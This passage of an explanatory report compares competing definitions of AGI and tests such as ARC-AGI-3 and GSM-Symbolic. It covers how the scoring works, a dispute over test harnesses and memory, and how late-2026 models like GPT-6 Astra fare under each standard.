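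Some definitions of AGI use economic results instead of tasks. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested world economic growth of 10% as the threshold for AGI. Accountants and statisticians could check either figure, but neither is good evidence of general intelligence. A narrow product could earn $100 billion, and a general one could earn very little if competitors drove its price down to cost. Fletcher and Khan add that a threshold in a contract affects incentives. Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so both companies had commercial reasons to hurry or delay announcing it, whatever the technology could do.

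Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes an "Economic Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. An AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and it passes if the employer hires it. Once AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. This version is unusually complete because it compares the agent with whomever the employer would otherwise have hired, sets a threshold for the share of jobs, and indirectly covers cost and reliability, which employers care about. It would be hard to carry out, because a single video call or office visit could reveal that the agent is an AI.

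### Levels of performance and grades of generality

Morris and colleagues prefer a scale to a single threshold. They rate systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. Their examples date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
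| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches or exceeds on most cognitive tasks, so it can be superhuman at a few things and still be only an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" (level 2) fits most earlier definitions best, but they match OpenAI's charter to Virtuoso (level 4). Which level fits the charter depends heavily on what it means by "humans". If it means the median skilled worker, level 2 is roughly enough, whereas level 4 requires outperforming nearly everyone in the trade.

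Showing that a system falls short of a level is easier than showing that it has reached one. A critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. To show that a system has reached a level, testers need a human baseline for each of a wide range of tasks, and they have to keep adding new tasks. Morris and colleagues described such a benchmark but didn't build it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later proposal from Google DeepMind, finds that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with human performance.

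Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality also comes in degrees, so a division into narrow and general is too crude. They propose five grades above zero:

- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
- G.2: it masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
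- G.3: it succeeds in several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.
- G.4: it succeeds in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Go-playing system AlphaGo a G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car a G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get a G.3, although Claude could use a browser and other tools and carry out longer sequences of actions. Separate scales, such as one for autonomy, record that difference. The generality grades are coarse, and from G.3 to G.4 they depend on the word "successfully", which has no pass mark. A forecast would have to combine them with a performance level.

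### Minimal AGI and the 1911 test

Shane Legg, who helped to devise universal intelligence, now also compares AI with people, using a scale described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond that range.

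Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, an entry in an archive of statements by AI leaders, adds a working criterion for Minimal AGI, which a system reaches when it no longer fails at cognitive tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person. The criterion is good at excluding uneven systems, because a system that excels at mathematics would still fall short if it miscounted the people in a room. Surprise is subjective, so testers would need to agree on who judges it and how many surprising failures to allow.

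The wording of such definitions also changes. Legg once described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus complained that this "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what he and Legg had publicly discussed the year before.

Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard by requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He also proposes an "Einstein Test", as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

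The cut-off date is a good way to avoid contamination. Today's models are trained on many texts that describe general relativity, so asking one to discover the theory wouldn't show that it could make the discovery itself. A 1911 cut-off would keep the theory out of the training data, so it could be used as a test. But the developers would have to train a new model on much less text and exclude later editions and commentaries that reveal the answer. The system would also start with some of Einstein's progress, since he had published one of the theory's central ideas, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, in 1907.

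The bigger difficulty is that the Einstein Test measures exceptional ability in one area, while Hassabis's definition covers a range of abilities. Almost everyone would fail the test, including people whose general intelligence nobody doubts, and a system could pass it yet plan a wedding very badly. The test is better seen as a check on high-level scientific originality.

### One model and several verdicts

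OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which collects Astra's results. OpenAI has since released a stronger version, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the original is well documented and its results show how much the choice of definition matters.

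Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored lower on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use (72.6%), and on Agents' Last Exam, which covers many sectors of the economy (59.3%). Lee found that it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

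The research group Epoch AI made the most direct comparison with employees by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the work by the standards they apply to people. Astra and Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 65%.

| Definition | Most relevant evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
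|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, level 1 (Emerging) | Useful results in mathematics, computer use, science and professional work | Met |
| Morris and colleagues, level 2 (Competent) | Exceptional at mathematics, but no human percentiles for most tasks | Plausible but not established |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Works across many different domains | At least G.3, arguably G.4 |
| OpenAI's charter | 65% on Epoch AI's work tasks, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Probably not met |
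| METR | The same results, and none for months-long projects across most occupations | Not met |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Strong on unfamiliar games, weaker at computer use, no systematic count of surprising failures | Undecided |
| Hassabis's full range | Uneven abilities, and no result on the 1911 test | Not established |

Some verdicts are favourable because the definition emphasises breadth and requires little skill. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued that then-current language models were already AGIs, since they could do many things that nobody had trained them to do. Musser (2026) notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Morris and colleagues reject this conclusion because a system that can attempt anything but often gets it wrong hasn't performed well enough. The unfavourable verdicts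 come from definitions that require a system to do whole jobs to a professional standard. The undecided verdicts are mostly due to missing human baselines, which better models won't supply.

Judgements of general intelligence can also depend on what counts as one system, since a forecaster who combines the best results of several systems is describing one that nobody has tested. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Legg's Full AGI includes exceptional achievements of this kind, but even a correct proof couldn't simply be credited to Astra, because another system found it.

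Newer models still fall short of these human standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. Mollick asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. By that test, Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it is often expert but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* calls current AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI".

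### Whether "human level" means anything

Majumdar argues that statements like these are too vague to be true or false without more detail. He says "human-level intelligence" has no definite meaning because people differ in upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or limit on resources for comparing them. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he also argues that people aren't truly general, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

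Majumdar instead defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as computing time and practice. If any of these is missing, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined.

He also proves that very small changes in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. Suppose the pass mark is 95% of tasks, and a system fails only at one kind of task, which makes up 4% of the mix. It passes with 96%. If that kind of task grows to 6% of the mix, the same system scores 94% and fails. This is a good reason to distrust narrow passes. With this kind of pass mark, though, a tiny change can only affect a system already close to the mark. A system that succeeds on 99% of tasks still passes unless more than 4% of the mix changes.

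He also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. Testers can still estimate a particular system's performance from a sample of tasks, as they can with universal intelligence.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, a group of 16 researchers, go beyond the problem of definition and argue that the field should stop treating AGI as its main goal. They describe six traps, all of which they think talk of AGI makes worse:

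- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they agree about what it means.
- Bad science: vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute, and researchers present exploratory findings as if they had predicted them.
- Presumed neutrality: a definition reflects someone's view of which abilities are valuable but passes as purely technical. They give universal intelligence as an example.
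- Goal lottery: money, luck or the pursuit of benchmark records determines the goal, instead of its merits.
- Generality debt: developers put off deciding what a tool is for because it is supposedly good for everything.
- Exclusion: affected communities and experts from other disciplines have little say.

They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals at once and involve more people in choosing them. In response to the objection that better definitions would be enough, they concede that the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues may avoid some of the traps. They still reject AGI as a goal because a single unifying aim conflicts with having many specific ones, and because careful definitions can't contain the hype around the word. If the field must have one overall goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings.

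Much of this doesn't apply to forecasting, because a prediction about AGI can be accurate even if AGI is a bad goal. The first two traps do apply. Two people who both expect AGI by 2050 agree about very little if one means METR's definition and the other means level 2. The point about hype also applies, because people can easily repeat a forecast's date without its definition.

The reply to both objections is that a vague term can be useful once someone has stated its thresholds. "Adult" is vague, and people's judgement doesn't suddenly change at 18, but a law that sets the voting age at 18 still settles who can vote. Morris and colleagues had in mind the published levels of driving automation, which similarly let regulators and carmakers discuss self-driving cars without agreeing on what driving essentially is. Majumdar's argument is compatible with this, because he objects to claims about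 AGI that leave out the tasks, the standard or the budget, and a forecaster can supply all three.

A stated threshold is still somewhat arbitrary, and critics can fairly say that it is too low or measures the wrong thing. But stating it gives them a definite claim to criticise, and everyone can see if its supporters later change it.

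## Measuring adaptability with unfamiliar puzzles and games

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure adaptability. They build on Chollet's idea that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, and they use ordinary people as the standard. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the tests and holds yearly contests on them. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

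ARC-AGI has three versions so far. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 consist of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games with no stated rules or goal. The best AI systems have now mastered or nearly mastered all three. The top score on the games rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September, in less than six months. How much this shows about adaptability depends on how the tests work, and especially on what information the testers let a model keep between moves.

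### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to apply the rule to it.

Suppose the first grid of each pair contains several grey outlines, and in the second grid the ones without gaps have turned solid red. The new grid contains a closed outline in the shape of an L, a square with a gap, and a closed ring inside another shape. Someone who had settled on the rule "fill in the squares" would get this wrong, because the fill depends on whether an outline is closed, whatever its shape. A harder puzzle might add a second rule, for example that a row of dots at the edge determines the fill colour.

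The grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and it comes with too few examples for the usual statistical learning. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3*, its technical report on the games, that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. More than 400 untrained people tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to make sure that people could solve all of them.

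AI systems made slow progress at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's statement that they took four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were hidden.

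ARC-AGI-2 remained a hard test for a little over a year. Its contest is harder than a test of commercial models, because the systems have to run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize (2025) reported a winning score of 24.03%, at $0.20 a puzzle, when the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6%. The 2026 results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% the foundation had set for its grand prize. Chen's system was also scored on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

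*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how another of the top-ranked 2026 entries works. Frieder built the system on an openly available Chinese language model, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model independently write small programs to transform the grids and test them on the examples. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

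Much simpler systems can also solve some of these puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each, using pattern-matchers that Case and Danger supplied. Faisal mentions a tiny network, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Nobody would call either system broadly adaptable, so a moderate score on the grid puzzles is weak evidence of adaptability. Scores above 90% are harder to explain by such simple methods.

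### A game without instructions

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to act to learn anything. Each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions, drawn from five keys, an undo button and a click on a chosen cell. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, stress that players get no list of objects, rule sheet or stated goal. The testers tell a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't matter.

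One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees coloured cells and has to find out which respond to the keys, which are walls, which are dangerous and what ends the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra handled this game in a set-up that let it write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then wrote a second for combat and a third to model the patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened.

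The first level of each game is deliberately easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation says the games test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out what to aim for, and planning. Working out what to aim for is new, because in the grid puzzles the solver always knows what kind of answer to give.

The designers make games that require only the basic knowledge of objects, shapes and goals that Chollet recommends, along with simple physics such as falling and bouncing. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects such as keys, and they don't rely on conventions such as green for "go". These restrictions are meant to make a language model's extra knowledge useless.

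Before adding a game to the test, the designers also compare it with the other games. They regard two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also run random players, which shouldn't solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries. Tutorial levels are an exception, and in one public game random play solves the first level once in 355 tries.

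### The people and the hidden games

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each and no instructions. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the foundation stopped any attempt that reached 30 minutes.

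A game qualified only if at least two people finished all its levels, and games that too few people solved went back to their developers. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can finish them all.

The final test has 135 games in three sets:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play. They are easier and serve as a demonstration.
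- 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. It has to send these games to the companies' servers, so there is a small risk of leaks.
- 55 fully private games for the yearly contest.

The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so that practice on the public set helps less. Scores on the public set are also a poor guide because the foundation published a program that gets 100% on it by replaying human players' moves.

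### How the score works

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the human baseline, which is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level (the higher of the middle two if the number of people is even). If h is 20 and the AI took 40 actions, it scores (20 ÷ 40)² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the squaring it would get 50%, which the foundation considers too generous for such inefficient play. The AI scores zero on any level it doesn't complete.

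The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow level scores of up to 132%, but the accompanying text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a rival harness and reports using the official scoring program, applies the cap after squaring. The difference affects only levels on which the AI beats the baseline.

The game score is an average of the level scores, with each level weighted by its number. Suppose an AI playing a five-level game matches the human baseline on levels 1, 2 and 4, takes 40 actions on level 3 where the baseline is 20, and never completes level 5. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 52%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 ÷ 15 or 67%, so unusually efficient play on some levels can't make up for failing to complete the last one. The overall result is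 the average over all games.

Very different performances can therefore produce the same score. An AI that finishes every level using twice as many actions as people do scores 25%, and one that plays as efficiently as people at first but then gets stuck might also score 25%.

People also get low scores. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would get 48%. One reason is that the baseline comes only from people who completed the level, while anyone who got stuck scores zero on it. Squaring also sharply lowers the scores of slow players, so someone who takes one and a half times the baseline number of actions gets 44%. An AI that scores 60% is therefore probably doing better than the average tester, though worse than a person who finishes every level at the baseline.

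To save money, the foundation stops a model when it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed with that many actions would earn at most 4%. But levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 2 never attempts the later levels, which have more weight.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can spend unlimited time computing between moves, and the score excludes the cost. Action efficiency is therefore a reasonable measure of how much experience a system needs, which is the easiest part of Chollet's formula to observe, but a bad measure of expense. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 for each game a human tester attempted.

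### Results from March to November 2026

The table shows leading scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes down. The provider's harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
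|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March score is from the technical report, and the May score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The July scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that doesn't specify the harness. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is also from that list. It was presumably achieved with the provider's harness, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard one.

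Only the strongest models do this well. In the same list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, though both solved more than three-quarters of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

Contest entries, which have to run offline, are somewhere in between. As of June, the leading entry was from the company Tufa Labs, and ARC Prize (2026) described it as a small open model that plays by writing and running code. The team found that hand-made tools hurt its performance, and credited its gains to better base models and the use of images. Tufa Labs later won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

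### OpenAI's experiment with memory

The gap between the two columns stems from a dispute in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple-looking games. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blamed much of the low score on the official harness in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

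OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before they reply. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 grids at one character per cell. One level of a public game takes people around 50 actions, so a model that took the same number would have lost the record of its first moves before finishing the level.

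Bigio and Sanders let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, in which the model works from a summary of the earlier conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. They didn't publish separate scores for the two changes. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the public games are the easier ones.

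However, ARC Prize's later tests on hidden games support the main finding. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score varied widely with reasoning effort, from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, usually for about half the cost. Even with reasoning switched off, changing to the provider's harness raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. That setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from better handling of the long record of moves.

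In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general settings are allowed if a company offers them to all its customers and didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

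The claim that Sol had beaten Opus 5 was still weak, because it compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden ones. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so the hidden games were harder for Sol.

### Whether memory belongs to the system

People who take the test remember what they were thinking a moment ago. To match the original conditions, they would have had to forget every thought after each move and rely on a few notes. Companies also sell their models with memory features switched on, so a score without them measures a product that few people use.

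ARC Prize still has reasons to use the standard harness. Every model gets the same simple interface, so differences between scores are more likely to come from the models. The provider's harness keeps reasoning that outsiders can't read, which makes it harder to know what helped. ARC Prize also says that the standard harness supplies all the information required to solve each game, and believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. Choosing what to write down is a useful skill, and Fable 5.2 is better at it than GPT-6.2 Astra, which outscores Fable 5.2 only with its provider's harness. A forecaster comparing the two models' adaptability would therefore reach a different conclusion from each column of scores.

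AI systems should be allowed to use their normal memory when tested against this forecast, because the sentence in GESDA's Radar is about AI systems in general and doesn't suggest that they would have to work without it. Under Chollet's distinction, a general memory feature is acceptable because it helps with any long task, but a harness built for these games is not, because it contains some of its designer's own work on them.

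The technical report gives an example of the second kind. A team at Duke University developed a harness while looking at a few public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. If the harness had made the model generally more adaptable, one would expect at least some improvement in both.

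But general help is hard to separate from custom help. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has a model write its hypothesis about a game's rules as a program, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, models that came out before GPT-6 Astra. The score is somewhat inflated, because they used a second model to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better result. ARC Prize hasn't verified it. Still, forming and testing hypotheses is about as general as a strategy can be. If a company built the same procedure into its product for all customers, Chollet's rule would seem to allow it. The foundation itself expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside commercial models.

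People see each game as a coloured picture, while the official harness gives models text that represents each cell by a number. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception rather than planning determines ARC-AGI-3 scores. The foundation disagrees, because a model given the right hand-made strategy can succeed with the same text input. This means the format doesn't make success impossible, but it could still make the games harder for a model than for a person. The near-perfect scores since September suggest that the format is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models.

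### What the near-perfect scores show

Within the limits of the test, there is strong evidence that Astra showed real adaptability. It hadn't been given the rules of the hidden games, which were designed to be unlike the public ones. On average, it needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. It also invented a compact notation to track each game, including object positions and the order of planned moves. This meets the working definition of adaptability in Højer and colleagues' survey.

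Once the leading models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. This surprised ARC Prize, which built the test and had expected that an AI able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people because it would have to explore more. Systems that search by brute force do need many more.

When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. ARC Prize says it also stated at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived. It took the same position in September, so it hasn't changed its standard by refusing to call Astra an AGI.

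The test is also narrow. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a limited format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and that they lack the complexity of the real world. A player has a handful of possible actions, always gets an accurate view of the screen, and loses little by making a mistake. Someone adapting to a new job may have to deal with colleagues who disagree about the goal and wait months to find out whether a decision was right. Astra, which outplayed people at these games, did much less well on Epoch AI's staff tasks.

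The history of the series is another reason for caution. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The harness explains some of that gap but probably not all of it, because with its memory restored Sol still got only 38.3% on the easier public games. Near-mastery of one unfamiliar format didn't carry over to the next, so a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over to another format either.

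It would also help to know how much the companies trained their models on similar games. The foundation warns that developers could generate many lookalikes for training, and it suspects that they did something similar with the grid puzzles. The hidden games would still be new to a model trained this way, but it would have less to work out. This possibility weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it, since the model would still have to discover each game's particular rules.

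Both readings of the scores are therefore partly right. The leading systems can adapt quickly to small, self-contained environments, which hardly any system could do at the start of 2026. The scores don't show whether they adapt as well to large, messy ones. Chollet's standard is much stricter than any single benchmark. He has said that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Mastering one test removes one set of such tasks, but the standard is met only after many attempts to find another set have failed.

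### ARC-AGI-4 and learning that lasts

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and can't be solved just by applying known ones. ARC Prize said in September that it was also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves.

This could make the next test less useful for a forecast about adaptability, because plenty of adaptable people never invent anything. People with no special training could do the tasks in the earlier versions, so an AI's failure was evidence that it lacked something ordinary people have. If ARC-AGI-4 requires originality that most people don't have either, failing it won't be evidence of such a gap, just as failing Hassabis's Einstein Test wouldn't be.

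None of the three existing versions measures learning that lasts. A person's attempt at a game ends within half an hour, and the standard harness keeps a model's notes for only one game. In Frieder's contest system, the learning consists of files that the system writes as it plays, which record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. These files survive when the model's working memory fills up, but the model's weights don't change in response to the test games.

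The notebook is clearly enough for a short game, and it might be enough for a job if the system can find the right notes when it needs them. But notes could become unmanageable after months of work, and some skills are hard to write down. The ARC-AGI scores don't show whether notes would be enough for a job, because no game lasts long enough for them to become a problem.

A suitable test could use the same kind of games. A system would play new ones every day for several weeks and could keep any notes or internal changes it made. Testers would check whether it was learning how to learn new games by seeing if it needed fewer actions on the hundredth than on the first. They would also bring back an early game without warning to measure how much it had retained. People would have to take the same test for comparison, because each person in the existing human data attended only one 90-minute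 session and never saw the same game twice.

Anyone forecasting "adaptability" has to decide whether the word includes getting steadily better at a job over months. The best systems can already learn to handle an unfamiliar environment within half an hour in at least one kind of test, but the ARC-AGI results don't show whether they can keep improving at a job over months.

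## Measuring generalisation to new cases

A test of generalisation requires a system to answer cases that differ from its training without practising on them first. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, lets a player learn a game by playing it. A system can generalise poorly and still adapt well. For example, GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of a set of problems in an obscure programming language when it had to answer straight away, and 98.8% when it could experiment.

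Cases can differ from training in several ways, and a system may cope with some changes but not others.

| What changes | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the details | A familiar sum with other names and numbers | GSM-Symbolic |
| The combination of parts | Known words in a command the system has never met | SCAN |
| A rule | Addition in base 8 instead of base 10 | Counterfactual tasks |
| The domain | Ordinary programming problems in an obscure language | EsoLang-Bench |

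On Chollet's scale, a change of details needs only local generalisation, while a new domain needs something closer to broad generalisation.

### The generalisation gap

A system's generalisation gap is its score on familiar cases minus its score on changed ones. Suppose a model gets 184 of 200 familiar items right (92%) and 148 of 200 altered items (74%). The gap is 18 percentage points. Another sample of items would have given a slightly different gap, and the standard error estimates how much it would vary:

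√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 11 to 25 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

This calculation treats every item as independent. If the altered items were instead 50 puzzles in four versions each, and the model always got all four versions right or all four wrong, the 200 altered items would give only as much information as 50 independent ones. The interval would then widen to about 5 to 31 points. But if each altered item is a version of one of the familiar items, the tester can compare them pair by pair. This usually narrows the interval, because a hard puzzle tends to be hard in both versions.

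The altered items may also be harder, and testing people on both sets would help to check this. If people's scores fell by 10 points too, only about 8 points of the model's gap would need another explanation. Testers should also report both scores, because a model that gets 20% on familiar items and 18% on altered ones has a small gap but does poorly on both.

### New items of a familiar kind

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school maths word problems. To make GSM-Symbolic, researchers turned 100 of them into templates. For example, "Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5" would become a sentence with blanks for the name and the three numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, making 5,000 new problems that need the same steps as the originals. All 25 language models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and the researchers suggested that the models' logical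 reasoning was limited.

That conclusion now looks premature. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for each template's difficulty. Only 8 had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers, contrary to what the test's creators had claimed, and correcting for this made the change non-significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change was also non-significant under all four other prompt formats they tried.

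A test with only 100 originals can easily miss a small drop, so a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that there was none. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that some newer small models, including Qwen3-4B, still do worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B's performance on altered problems depends partly on how developers train it. It scored 70.5% on GSM-Symbolic after ordinary training on worked solutions, and 78.4% after training focused on the logical relationships in a problem. None of these results concerns the leading models of late 2026.

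### New combinations of familiar parts

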